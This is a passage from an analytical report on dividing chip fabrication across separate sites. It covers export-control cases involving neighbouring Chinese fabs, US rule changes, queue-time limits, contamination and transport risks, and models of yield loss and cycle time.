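Moving wafers is much easier over short distances. A company with neighbouring fabs can send a batch of wafers next door when the machines in one building are full or only the other building has the right machine. Production planners call this cross-fab routing. Ceiling rails in a covered bridge can carry the wafer pods between the buildings automatically.

Such a link could handle even a step-type split. The 28,000 transfers a month in the running example come to about 39 an hour. If each lot went through 900 steps and each step needed a move, the same plant under one roof would already need up to about 250 moves an hour between machines, so sending some of those pods across a bridge would make little difference to the production line.

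*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article, describes two buildings that belong to SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors. An automated overhead track can move wafers between them, so the article calls them effectively one fab. US export rules nevertheless treated them separately. One building makes advanced chips and was on the Entity List, a US government list of organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The other officially ran only older processes and could import most advanced equipment.

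The same article describes a group of fabs linked to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs AI chips. One of them, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. Pengjin was not on the list. It presented itself as a start-up working with gallium nitride, a material for power and radio chips, but it could buy nearly all the equipment for making 7 nm processors. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had a new fab next to SMIC in Shenzhen.

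Patel and colleagues use satellite images to show how close the buildings are. The images cannot reveal what crosses between them.

| Buildings | What the images and public records show | What Patel and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Two SMIC fabs | A link joins them, and only one was on the Entity List | The advanced fab uses machines in the other building |
| Pengjin and PXW | Pengjin's cleanroom is across the street from PXW, and only PXW was listed | The two will share imported equipment |
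| Pensun and SMIC in Shenzhen | The two sites are neighbours, and only SMIC was listed | The two share equipment or will do so |

The inference is strongest for the SMIC bridge, because a company has little reason to build an automated wafer track between two fabs unless it wants to move wafers between them. The bridge does not prove that wafers for AI chips cross it, since SMIC might use it only for older products or for one shared operation such as testing.

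Nearness alone is weaker evidence that Pengjin and Pensun share, because chip plants often cluster where they can get the gases, water, power and skilled workers they all need. The two have a motive to share, given their links to Huawei and the value of unrestricted imports, but the images don't show that they do.

"Sharing" can also mean two things. A wafer may travel to a machine in the neighbouring building and come back, which divides the process between buildings. Or the unlisted company may import a machine and then move it to the listed one. Patel and colleagues suggest that companies could also deliver equipment to a warehouse and later install it in any fab they like. Moving the machine breaks the export rules but doesn't divide production, so the Huawei cases may have little to do with split fabs.

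McGuire (2025), a former US official, later described a similar pattern in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a congressional committee. He lists Huawei-linked fabs that were still missing from the Entity List and says that many stand across the street from listed ones. He also names new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that officially work at 28 nm. He writes that evidence suggests they are developing more advanced processes, but he does not present that evidence.

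The Huawei-linked network is large enough to matter whichever kind of sharing takes place. Patel and colleagues estimated that its fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would together make them the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

These fabs are poor models for a hidden one. Their owners want regulators to treat neighbouring buildings as unrelated, but they don't try to hide them. Patel and colleagues say they easily found the sites with a few satellite photographs. Putting the parts of a fab side by side makes production easier, but it also puts the buildings, power lines and gas plants back in one place.

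### How US rules have responded

US controls on chipmaking equipment have relied heavily on the Entity List, an approach that assumes officials can tell which company and which fab will use a machine. Patel and colleagues argue that regulators should instead treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because a company can set up an unlisted neighbour faster than officials can list it. They recommend updating the list monthly and checking what stands near each buyer.

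Five weeks after their article, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), issued new restrictions on chipmaking equipment. A companion rule expanded the Entity List, partly to reduce the risk of diversion. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports 140 new entries and eight new "red flags", or warning signs for exporters. For 16 companies on the list, the rules also restrict equipment made outside the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). These restrictions exempt equipment from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, two of the main suppliers.

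SMIC now faces a presumption that officials will refuse any licence, except for equipment to make 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm plant, which they consider case by case. Wafer size is a firmer boundary than a promise to make only older chips, because advanced production uses only 300 mm wafers, as McGuire points out, and most machines built for 200 mm wafers cannot process them. A neighbouring 200 mm fab would therefore be of little use to an advanced production line.

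The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out further checks for foundries and separate packaging companies. The rule responds to a different kind of evasion, in which Huawei obtained nearly three million dies for its AI processors from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which ordered them as its own. Packaging usually happens at a separate plant, so a second company handles the chips before they reach the customer and may notice that something is wrong.

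The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, reported in 2026 that the rule still has gaps. For example, some Chinese designers can order chips without prior approval if each chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Neither change solves the problem of neighbouring fabs, because officials still have to identify which companies to restrict. The committee cites Huali, a Chinese chipmaker that was reportedly preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai while still off the Entity List. By the time the United States and its allies agree to restrict such a fab, it may already have all the machines it needs.

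Inspecting machines after they are sold is also difficult. The committee quotes a letter in which members of Congress write that US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check how a fab uses a machine. Arranging a visit can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors.

McGuire and the committee therefore want countrywide restrictions. McGuire proposes controls on all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers. The committee supports the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170), a bill that would restrict access to the most important machines for every buyer in China. Under the bill, the US government would first ask allies to adopt matching limits, then use its own powers over foreign-made equipment to close any remaining gaps. The committee cites EUV machines as a precedent. The Netherlands has kept them out of all of China since 2019, and the committee reports that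 Chinese companies still cannot make 5 nm chips at scale.

A countrywide limit on machine imports is particularly useful against a divided fab, because spreading the machines over several buildings doesn't reduce the number that must enter the country. That number may even rise, since each site needs its own spare machines. Officials also don't need to know how wafers move between the sites.

Such a limit has much less effect on machines that are already in China. McGuire reports that Chinese buyers bought 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. These are the most capable lithography machines after EUV. The MATCH Act would also forbid companies to service controlled machines at advanced Chinese fabs. McGuire expects that without such a ban, China may be able to maintain its current 7 nm production for the foreseeable future.

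## Waiting limits, contamination and damage when wafers travel

SK hynix appears to send half-made memory wafers across the Yellow Sea, but it can choose the stage at which they leave. At many stages a wafer cannot wait long enough to travel, because its surface is reacting with the air or with chemicals left over from the last step. Process engineers therefore set queue-time limits, which cap the wait between certain pairs of steps.

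The waiting time runs from the end of the first step to the start of the second, so it includes queueing, loading and transport. A limit can also cover a run of several steps, which *Production Scheduling with Queue-time Constraints* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2014) calls a queue-time zone. Some limits overlap, with the second starting before the first has ended. *Data analytics for time constraint adherence prediction* (May, Maucher and colleagues, 2021) calls runs with overlapping limits "time constraint tunnels". A wafer lot in such a tunnel has no safe place to stop until the run ends.

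Chipmakers tend to keep their actual limits secret. Most of the public evidence comes from experiments on how fast a surface degrades and from example values in papers on factory scheduling.

### Four reactions that start when a wafer waits

Bare silicon grows a thin layer of oxide in air. Before a fab grows new crystal on the silicon, it removes this oxide, often with dilute hydrofluoric acid, which leaves hydrogen atoms bonded to the surface. The hydrogen blocks oxygen only temporarily, and any oxide that grows back causes faults in the new crystal.

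Wostyn, Rondas and colleagues (2014), in *Use of a Purged FOUP to Improve H-Terminated Silicon Surface Stability*, measured how quickly this happens. They left hydrogen-covered wafers for an hour in an open pod docked to a machine, then grew a layer of silicon-germanium on top. Wafers kept in an ordinary pod scattered significantly more light, a sign of poorer crystal. Nitrogen flowing through the pod reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

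An open pod is a harsher test than a closed one, so one hour is not a firm limit for a journey. Other processes also tolerate longer waits. Tu, Chen and Liu (2010), in *Shop-Floor Control for Batch Operations with Time Constraints in Wafer Fabrication*, use nine hours in a worked example for the wait between a wet etch and a furnace. But newer transistors have made the problem worse, because fabs used to remove regrown oxide by baking wafers in hydrogen at more than 800 °C, and that much heat can round the corners of the thin silicon fins in modern transistors.

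Photoresist can spoil within minutes. In the resists that fabs use for fine patterns, light releases a little acid, and when the fab bakes the wafer, the acid makes the surrounding resist soluble. Traces of ammonia and related compounds called amines in ordinary air neutralise the acid near the surface. The resist there then doesn't dissolve properly, so the top of each line comes out too wide, a fault known as T-topping. In bad cases, neighbouring lines join.

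In *The impact of airborne molecular bases on DUV photoresists*, Ruede, Ercken and Borgers (2001) left wafers coated with four resists in cleanroom air for 15, 30 and 45 minutes. The air held about 6 parts per billion of airborne bases, compared with less than 1 inside the exposure machine. For the three resists that work with 248 nm light, the line width changed by between 0.037 and 0.368 nm per minute for each part per billion. At those rates, 15 minutes in the cleanroom would change a line's width by 3 to 33 nm. The most sensitive of the three was for lines 180 nm wide, and advanced chips have lines about a tenth of that width.

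Some resists last much longer. *Environmental stability of 193 nm single layer chemically amplified resists* (1999) mentions deep-ultraviolet resists that stay stable for several hours after exposure, and Toukhy, Paunescu and Chen's *A study on post-exposure delay of negative tone resist and its chemistry* (2011) reports one that held its line width for up to 72 hours. For the metal-oxide resists now coming into use for EUV, the amount of oxygen around the wafer during the bake changes how much light they need, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* (2026).

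Fabs now normally avoid the wait by linking the exposure machine to the track that coats and bakes the wafers. Oikawa, Hatakenaka and colleagues (1995), in *Effect of reducing the contaminant concentration*, linked the two machines, enclosed the path between them and filtered its air. Their resists showed no T-topping. Ruede and colleagues note that the danger ends once the fab has developed the resist.

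The third reaction follows etching. Plasma etchers often use gases that contain carbon and fluorine, and some of the fluorine stays on the wafer. In moist air, it forms hydrofluoric acid, which attacks exposed metal and leaves metal salts. *Residue growth on metallic-hard mask after dielectric etching in fluorocarbon-based plasmas* reports that these deposits grow with time in air. They can cause gaps in the wiring's lines and vias.

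Posseme, Bouyssou and colleagues (2009), in *Post Etch Treatments as Solution to Limit or Prevent Residue Growth*, found that fluorine made up 33 percent of the surface of a titanium nitride film after etching. Treating the film with a second plasma of hydrogen, oxygen or ammonia before it left the etcher cut the fluorine to between 8 and 13 percent and greatly reduced residue growth. A methane plasma left 28 percent but prevented the growth entirely, because it covered the surface with a thin layer of carbon.

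A closed pod doesn't solve this problem, because the wafers carry fluorine into it. In *Ambient gas control in slot-to-slot space inside FOUP to suppress Cu-loss*, Kamoshima, Fujii and colleagues (2007) studied wafers that lost copper while waiting between etching and wet cleaning. Yield loss depended strongly on how long a wafer waited and where it sat in the pod. They attribute this to fluorine evaporating from residue on the wafers into the narrow spaces between them, where it speeds up the oxidation of copper. *Yield enhancement through new solutions for queue time containment* (2008) likewise traces crystals on etched wafers to moisture and acids released inside the pod. Removing the moisture and acids with a vacuum raised yield by up to 7 percent.

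Copper is vulnerable again after polishing, which removes the excess metal and leaves the tops of the copper lines bare until a deposition machine seals them with a cap. Oxide that forms before then weakens the bond between the copper and the cap. *Impacts of Post-Cu CMP Queue Time on Reliability* (2024) found that a long wait made the wiring more prone to electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms along a line until it breaks. The insulation also deteriorated significantly in chips with the most advanced insulator, ultra-low-k. A light second polish repaired the electromigration problem.

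This kind of damage may not show up in the fab's tests, because it shortens the chip's life instead of stopping it from working. An IBM study, *Processing and moisture effects on TDDB for Cu/ULK BEOL structures*, notes that the insulation between copper lines usually breaks down where it meets the cap, and that moisture and a wait before capping can weaken this boundary. Another waiting limit applies before the copper is polished. Bunke, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Post Cu CMP cleaning process evaluation for 32nm and 22nm technology nodes*, link hollow lines and branching copper growths partly to the wait between plating the copper and heating it, as well as to the wait before capping.

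Few public sources give the etching or copper limits in hours. Tu and colleagues cite copper oxidation and fluorine deposits as the reasons for setting limits, and their example allows nine hours before a furnace step and four hours after it. These limits are for furnace steps, but they suggest that typical limits are hours rather than days.

### Which steps have to stay at one site

These reactions make many of the divisions in a step-type split impractical. Cleaning has to be close to the furnace or deposition machine that comes next. Exposure, baking and developing belong together, as do etching and the clean that removes its residue. In the copper wiring, plating, heating, polishing and capping also belong together. An etching site therefore needs cleaning machines, and a copper polishing site needs deposition machines.

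This makes the most extreme split, with a separate site for every kind of step, nearly impossible for an advanced chip. Extra cleaning machines would help a little, because a site could clean a late lot again before a furnace step. They would not help with etch residue, which starts to react as soon as the wafer meets moist air.

Lithography is easier to separate. Wafers can arrive before they are coated with resist and leave after it is developed, so they never travel while the resist is sensitive. None of the four reactions clearly rules out a separate site for ion implantation either. But in the fab model of Kopp and colleagues, some of the sequences of steps with a time limit include lithography, so wafers would sometimes have to travel between sites within that limit. The lithography site could avoid some of these trips by doing the neighbouring steps itself, but every machine it added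 would make it more like a complete fab.

A stage split has only one or two cuts, which are much easier to place. A completed metal layer is a natural stopping point once it is capped, because the copper is no longer exposed.

### How close fabs run to their limits

In a study presented at the 2020 Winter Simulation Conference, Kopp and colleagues tested how well a busy fab can keep to its waiting limits. They simulated a plant with 913 machines that starts 400 lots a week and uses its busiest lithography machines about 97 percent of the time. They compared rules for choosing which waiting lot a machine should take next, and ran each version ten times over two simulated years.

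Under a rule that ignored the waiting limits, lots were late in 17.5 percent of the stretches they went through, and more than four hours late in 11.7 percent. Two other rules, which gave priority to lots whose time was running out, cut the share of late lots to just over 9 percent and left average cycle time almost unchanged at under 38 days.

The researchers then made the problem harder by adding waiting limits to all work on the two busiest groups of lithography machines. Lots were late 21 percent of the time under the first rule and about 14 percent under the others. Holding lots back at the start of a stretch when the machines ahead were crowded helped. With the strictest holding policy, the share of late lots fell to about 8.6 percent under the better rules, and the cycle time rose by less than a day. Under the rule that ignored the limits, the same policy raised the average cycle time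 to more than 63 days.

These percentages are not realistic estimates of losses. Each product has an average of about 27 stretches with waiting limits, so if the fab scrapped every late lot, a 9.4 percent chance of lateness on each stretch would leave only about 7 percent of lots. In the model, late lots continue through production, so it is better for comparing rules than for predicting yield.

Its figures for spare time are more useful for judging a split fab. In the standard version of the model, lots started the last step of a stretch an average of only 2.3 to 2.6 hours before the limit. A three-hour trip between sites would exceed that margin. Some limits are looser than others, so not every lot would be late, but the plant in the model already misses many limits without any road transport.

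In *Scheduling batches with time constraints in wafer fabrication*, Pirovano, Ciccullo and colleagues (2020) worked on the same problem at an STMicroelectronics fab in Catania, Italy. They studied lots that go through cleaning and then one or two furnace steps. The plant has to re-clean a lot that waits too long after cleaning, and scrap one that waits too long between the two furnaces.

The researchers designed two scheduling methods and simulated them with nine days of production data. The first forms a batch of lots at the cleaning stage and keeps it together throughout. It releases the batch only if the queue at the first furnace is short enough, and it reserves a place in the second furnace. The second method forms new batches at every step, and every simulation of it ended with some lots scrapped. The first method avoided scrap in nearly all the versions that reserved the second furnace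 straight after cleaning, but not in those that waited four hours. STMicroelectronics adopted the first method, and a standard measure of machine productivity rose by 7 percent.

Both studies show that a fab can manage tight waiting limits if it tracks what the machines ahead are doing. Cho and colleagues designed their system to decide within five minutes whether a lot may enter a stretch of steps with a waiting limit, using data that the fab updates every ten minutes. Separate sites could easily share such data, but traffic would make arrival times less certain. To be safe, the receiving site would have to keep machines free for lots that might be late, which is expensive because the machines cost so much.

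### What can go wrong on the road

Even a wafer that can safely wait may suffer damage on the way. Inside a pod, each wafer rests on small supports near its edge. Vibration rubs the wafers against these supports, producing specks of silicon and plastic that stay inside the closed pod. A hard knock can chip or crack a wafer. Wafers get a much rougher ride on a road between sites than on the ceiling rails inside a fab.

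Changes in air pressure are another problem because a pod is not perfectly airtight. The pressure in an aircraft at cruising height is roughly three-quarters of that at sea level, so about a quarter of the gas in a vented pod leaks out during the climb. Outside air replaces it during the descent and may bring in moisture and ammonia, so a pod full of nitrogen would lose some of its protection. Water can also condense on the wafers when they move from a cold vehicle into a warm building.

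Copper can also damage other wafers. It moves quickly through silicon and ruins transistors, so fabs keep wafers with exposed copper away from machines that handle wafers at the transistor stage. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, says the steps most likely to spread copper are copper polishing, copper deposition, heating after plating, capping and via etching. Fabs clean the backs and edges of wafers to stop copper from rubbing off on equipment.

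If transistors and wiring are made at separate sites, nearly all the copper stays at the wiring site. If the sites are instead split by type of step, the same etching site would receive lots from both halves of the process. It would need separate machines and pods for each half, and someone would have to keep the pods apart on every trip.

Every transfer also involves more handling, because chipmakers normally ship wafers in boxes that hold them more firmly than a FOUP does. A machine has to move the wafers from the FOUP to the box before shipping and back again on arrival. With 140 transfers, each lot changes containers 280 times, and each change could scratch a wafer or let in dust.

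### Protection and its costs

Standard precautions deal with many of these hazards. A sealed bag around the box keeps out moisture, and nitrogen inside it slows oxidation. The engineer Robert Pagliaro calls nitrogen-filled pods a very effective safeguard for wafers that wait between an acid clean and crystal growth, though the results of Wostyn and colleagues suggest the protection is incomplete. A protective film can cover a sensitive surface if the next site can remove it without harming the layers below. On arrival, workers clean the outside of the container, open it in filtered air, then inspect the wafers and, if possible, clean them.

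These precautions add up when a lot is transferred many times. Suppose that each transfer adds just four operations: packing, unpacking, inspection and cleaning. A lot that goes to a separate lithography site and back for each of 70 mask layers would be transferred 140 times, adding 560 operations to the roughly 900 in the process itself. Even if the four operations took only an hour per transfer, they would add almost six days.

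Thorough cleaning, the most useful precaution, would also be ruled out for half of those trips, because a wafer leaving the lithography site carries a fresh resist pattern that cleaning would damage. A particle that lands on the wafer during the journey can block etching and leave a permanent fault in the layer. The receiving site could inspect the wafer and send it back for a new pattern, but this would add two more transfers.

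Some people in the industry have recently questioned whether chipmaking needs such large cleanrooms. In a January 2026 interview reported in Hornbeck's *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers* (2026), Elon Musk argued that modern fabs are "getting cleanrooms wrong" and promised to eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar inside a future Tesla plant for 2 nm chips. The remark started a debate about whether fabs could seal off the wafers and rely less on clean air in the building. According to 差评's *想让黄仁勋当CEO？* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, construction of Musk's chip plant, Terafab, began in Texas in August. The plant therefore has no yield results yet to support his claim.

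Musk has a point, since the cleanest air in a fab is already inside the pods and machines. But machines have to be opened for repairs, and Ruede and colleagues warn that unfiltered air can enter an exposure machine during routine maintenance. Sealing the wafers also doesn't remove the fluorine and moisture they carry into the pod. If the idea works, each site in a split fab could have a smaller cleanroom, but many of the waiting limits would remain.

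### How small losses add up

The simple yield model used above for split test chips can show what repeated transfers would do to a large one. If each transfer adds the same number of defects, the share of chips that work is:

Y = e^(−A(D + Nd))

A is again the chip's area, and D is now the defect density when the whole process takes place at one site. The new term, Nd, is the number of transfers, N, multiplied by d, the number of killing defects per square centimetre that each transfer adds. The formula can also be written as e^(−AD) × e^(−ANd). The first factor is the yield at a single site and the second is the fraction of that yield left after the transfers, so the proportion lost to transfers doesn't depend on how good the original process is.

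If d is 0.0005, a value assumed rather than measured, each trip adds roughly one killing defect for every three wafers. For the running example's chip of 8 square centimetres, one transfer multiplies the yield by 0.996, which is hardly noticeable. With 140 transfers the factor is 0.57. If D is 0.1, a wafer with 65 chips would yield about 29 good ones at a single site and about 17 after 140 transfers.

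Some transfers will also destroy a whole lot, for example through an accident or a missed time limit. If the chance is 0.1 percent per transfer, the share of lots that survive N transfers is 0.999^N. About 87 percent survive 140 transfers, so the example plant would lose about 26 of the 200 lots it starts each month, along with the machine time already spent on them.

| Division | N | Yield multiplied by | Lots that survive | Good chips compared with one site |
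|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEOL and BEOL apart | 1 | 0.996 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Three successive stages | 2 | 0.992 | 99.8% | 99% |
| All lithography at its own site | 140 | 0.57 | 87% | 50% |
| Four transfers for every mask layer | 280 | 0.33 | 76% | 25% |

The results for many transfers depend heavily on the assumed number of defects added per transfer and the assumed chance of losing a lot. To keep the yield loss from 140 transfers below 10 percent, each transfer could add only about one killing defect for every 15 wafers. If the chance of losing a lot were 1 percent per transfer instead of 0.1 percent, only about 24 percent of lots would survive all 140 transfers.

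The model is also pessimistic in some respects. Defects often cluster on the same few chips, which leaves more of the others intact, and designers can include spare circuits so that a chip survives a defect. Smaller chips would lose much less yield. At the same d, a chip of 1 square centimetre would lose only about 7 percent of its yield over 140 transfers.

SK hynix's apparent route between Wuxi and Icheon does not show that d is low enough for a split with many transfers. Even if each trip added 0.01 killing defects per square centimetre, 20 times the figure assumed here, two trips would reduce the yield of 1-square-centimetre memory chips by only about 2 percent, a loss the company could easily accept. At the same rate, 140 trips would leave almost no working 8-square-centimetre chips.

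## Longer cycle times and more unfinished wafers

Even if transport damaged no wafers, a divided fab would take longer to make each chip. A stage split with a single transfer might add only hours, while a step-type split could add weeks or months. The fab would also hold more unfinished wafers at any given time, and more would be at risk when a machine malfunctioned.

### Why wafers wait in an ordinary fab

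Long waits are still normal in modern fabs. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) analyses a year of records covering 16,305 lots and 500 machines at a Bosch plant in Reutlingen, Germany, that makes sensors for cars and consumer electronics. Half of the lots spent more than 70 percent of their time waiting. Waiting time runs from when a lot leaves one machine until it enters the next, so it includes the moves between machines.

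The Bosch products have only 13 to 43 layers, but the fab model of Hassoun and colleagues gives a similar result for a more complex chip with 44 mask layers. One lot of these wafers takes 28.7 days to get through a nearly empty fab. When the fab is full, the typical lot takes about 2.6 times as long, or roughly 75 days. Transport accounts for very little of that time, because each move takes 5 to 10 minutes and the moves for all 632 steps add up to a little over three days. At the same ratio, the running example's 90 days would be about 34 days of processing and internal moves and 56 days of waiting.

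Variability causes lots to queue. *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* (Chance and Robinson, 2000) gives the example of a machine that takes exactly 15 minutes per lot and receives a lot exactly every 15 minutes. The machine is always busy and no lot waits. If the processing time instead varies between 10 and 20 minutes, the next lot waits five minutes after a 20-minute lot, but after a 10-minute lot the machine stands idle for five minutes that it can't recover. The queue therefore tends to grow unless the machine has some spare time.

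In most fabs, waiting times rise steeply once the load passes about 85 percent of capacity, so planners typically leave about 15 percent of each machine group's time idle. Chen and colleagues reported in 1988 that chipmakers wanted their critical machines to be idle no more than 10 percent of the time.

Travel between sites adds to a lot's total waiting time, even though lots already spend much of their time in queues. If every lot reaches a machine six hours later than before, the lots still arrive in the same order and with the same gaps between them, so the queue is just as long.

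### The time that transfers add

The cycle time of a divided fab is:

T = T0 + N(h + w + t + r)

T0 is the cycle time at a single site, and N is again the number of transfers. The terms in brackets are the hours per transfer for packing (h), waiting for a vehicle (w), travel (t), and receipt (r), which includes unpacking and inspection.

This example assumes that each transfer between sites takes six hours: one for packing, two waiting for a vehicle, one for the journey and two for receipt. That is about 48 times as long as an average move inside the fab described by Hassoun and colleagues. If the example plant puts all its lithography at a separate site, N is 140 and the transfers take 840 hours, or 35 days, which raises the cycle time from 90 days to 125. If the plant only separates the transistor stage from the wiring stage, N is 1 and the cycle time rises by six hours.

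The table shows how much time the transfers add to the original 90 days if each one takes two, six or twelve hours.

| Division | N | Added at 2 hours each | Added at 6 hours each | Added at 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEOL and BEOL apart | 1 | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Three successive stages | 2 | 4 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |
| All lithography at its own site | 140 | 12 days | 35 days | 70 days |
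| Four transfers for every mask layer | 280 | 23 days | 70 days | 140 days |

A two-hour transfer between sites would be hard to achieve, because it leaves one hour for packing and receipt and another for the vehicle to arrive and make the trip. A transfer could easily take twelve hours if the sites were far apart or vehicles ran only a few times a day. Many steps also have queue-time limits of less than six hours, so some transfers would be impossible even if the owner accepted the delay.

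Moving the sites closer together saves little time, because most of the delay comes from packing, dispatching and receiving each lot. In the six-hour case, the journey takes only one hour. If the sites were next door but still handled every lot this way, 140 transfers would add 29 days instead of 35. Adjoining fabs avoid most of the delay only if an automatic track carries the pods directly between the buildings.

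The formula leaves out another delay. Vehicles deliver lots in groups, so the lots have to queue when they arrive. Chance and Robinson give the example of four lots that reach a machine together every hour. The machine needs 15 minutes for each, so the lots wait 22.5 minutes on average, whereas they would not wait at all if they arrived evenly spaced. In the running example, about 19 lots an hour would travel to the lithography site. If a vehicle left every four hours, lots would wait two hours for it on average, and each delivery would bring about 78 lots. The site would need most of the next four hours to process them, so the average lot could wait nearly two hours more. Over 70 visits, that could add about five days. More frequent departures would reduce both delays but increase vehicle traffic.

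Transfers slow urgent lots proportionally more than ordinary ones, because priority lets a lot skip the queue for a machine but doesn't shorten the time needed to pack, drive and inspect it. In the model of Hassoun and colleagues, 2.5 percent of lots have priority over all the others, and the fastest of them get through a full fab almost as quickly as an empty one. An urgent lot in the running example might therefore take about 34 days at a single site. With 140 six-hour transfers, it would take 69 days, twice as long, while an ordinary lot would take 39 percent longer.

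Rapidus, the Japanese company that promises urgent lots in 15 days, plans to do wafer processing and packaging in one facility, partly to save time between them, according to Tom's Hardware. It evidently considers even the industry's usual single transfer worth avoiding, at least for customers in a hurry. Adding 140 six-hour transfers would more than triple its 15-day target.

### More wafers in progress

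A longer cycle time means more unfinished wafers. The relationship is known as Little's law:

unfinished wafers = output rate × cycle time

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) illustrates the law with a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress, so the average wafer takes 45 days. The law holds regardless of how many machines the factory has or the order in which they process lots. It requires a steady state, in which the averages stay the same over time, so it does not apply to a plant that is still starting up. The memory maker Micron (2020) teaches its supply-chain staff to use the same calculation to set targets for unfinished stock.

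The example plant starts 5,000 wafers a month, or about 167 a day. If it loses none of them, it holds 15,000 unfinished wafers at a cycle time of 90 days and about 20,800 at 125 days. The 140 transfers add about 5,800 unfinished wafers, or 233 lots. The increase would be about 1,900 wafers with two-hour transfers and about 11,700 with twelve-hour transfers. A stage split with one six-hour transfer adds only about 42 wafers, fewer than two lots.

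Little's law also gives the number of extra lots at each stage of the move between sites. With the six hours divided as above, about 39 lots would be on the road at any moment, 78 would be waiting for a vehicle, and 117 would be going through packing or receipt. Each extra lot needs a sealed container, and the sites need more racks. This is inconvenient but manageable, since the plant already has to store or process 600 lots.

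The money tied up in the extra wafers would not stop a government either. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* prices an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so 5,800 finished wafers would be worth about $116 million to $174 million. The extra wafers would cost well below this, because the average wafer in progress is only about half finished and the price includes the seller's profit. Even the upper figure is not much more than SemiAnalysis's figure of $150 million for a single EUV machine.

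A stage split might hold more stock than the formula implies, because the owner could keep a reserve of wafers between the two sites. Ordinary chipmakers sometimes do this within their own process. EmbeddedRelated describes the "wafer bank", a store of partly processed wafers that a company can finish in different ways as orders come in. Pericom, an American firm, reported in 2013 that it could turn banked wafers into various products in as little as five weeks. In a divided fab, a reserve would keep the second site working when the first broke down or a delivery was late. A week's reserve in the example would be about 1,170 wafers and would add a week to the cycle time.

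The larger stock matters most when a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a machine halfway through the process starts causing damage that only the final electrical test reveals. At a single site, the first damaged wafer reaches the test about 45 days later, and by then about 7,500 wafers have passed the faulty step. If splitting production raises the cycle time to 125 days and the transfers are evenly spread through the process, the delay is about 62 days and about 10,400 wafers have passed. The faulty machine may be one of several that do the same step, in which case only its share of these wafers is lost, but that loss is still 39 percent larger than at a single site.

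Fabs catch most faults much earlier than this by measuring wafers between steps. A divided fab could do the same, but it would need measuring machines at every site. If it sent wafers elsewhere for measurement, a machine that processed one lot an hour would process six more lots, or 150 wafers, while the first lot was in transit.

Lots also wait for people. At the Hewlett-Packard research fab that Chen and colleagues studied, lots spent about 35 percent of their time on hold, waiting for an engineer to look at them or decide what to do next. A production fab should have fewer such holds, but if it is split across sites, the engineer who understands the problem may not be where the wafers are.

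### Smaller groups of machines

A stage split avoids most of the transport delay, but lots may wait longer for machines. In a single fab, several machines of the same kind can serve one queue. If those machines are divided between two sites, a machine at one site may stand idle while lots queue at the other.

The simplest queueing model shows how large this effect can be. Let ρ be the share of the time that each machine is busy. The average wait before processing, measured in average processing times, is:

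- One machine with its own queue: ρ / (1 − ρ)
- Two machines that share a queue: ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

When two machines share a queue and are busy 90 percent of the time, lots wait an average of 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3 processing times. If the machines are separated and each gets half of the lots, the average wait rises to 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 processing times, even though the machines do the same amount of work. For a step that takes an hour, the wait grows from a little over four hours to nine.

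The model assumes that lots arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that machines take them in order of arrival. The machines are identical and never break down. Processing times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Chance and Robinson warn that real processing times in a fab usually vary less.

A common measure of variability is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 1 for an exponential distribution. In the Bosch data, Manafzadeh Dizbin found values mostly between 0.8 and 1.8 for the gaps between arriving lots, most commonly close to 1, so the model's arrivals are fairly realistic. For processing times, the values were mostly between 0.2 and 0.7. A standard correction for a single machine multiplies the wait by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is this measure for the processing times. It reduces the wait of 9 processing times to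 between 4.7 and 6.7. The wait for two machines with a shared queue falls by about the same proportion, so separating the machines still roughly doubles the wait.

Two other findings are reasons not to treat 4.3 and 9 as forecasts for a real plant. In the Bosch plant, long processing times tended to follow one another, which lengthens queues much as greater variability does. INFICON, which sells software to fabs, analyzed a year and a half of data in *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* and found that machine use had less effect on cycle time than theory predicts. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. INFICON suggests that some machines get extra staff when they become busy, which offsets the longer queue. If so, the correlation does not refute the theory, because it compares machines that received different amounts of help.

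The loss from splitting a machine group also depends on the group's size. In the same simple model, ten machines with one queue have an average wait of about 0.7 processing times at 90 percent use, and splitting them into two groups of five raises it to about 1.5. The wait still roughly doubles, but it was short to begin with. A very large fab could therefore divide most of its machine groups without much delay. The example plant is small, so more of its groups would have only two or three machines.

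To estimate the total roughly, suppose that a tenth of the example's 56 days of waiting happens in front of pairs of machines, and that a stage split separates every pair. The wait there would grow from 5.6 days to nearly 12. The plant's single transfer adds only six hours, so separating the machines would add about 25 times as much time as the transfer.

This may be too pessimistic, because some machines don't share work even within a single fab. Chen and colleagues found that two apparently identical machines often gave slightly different results, so engineers chose a particular one for each operation. Fabs also keep many machines for copper wiring apart from those for transistors. Where machines already have separate queues, a stage split can move some of them elsewhere without loss.

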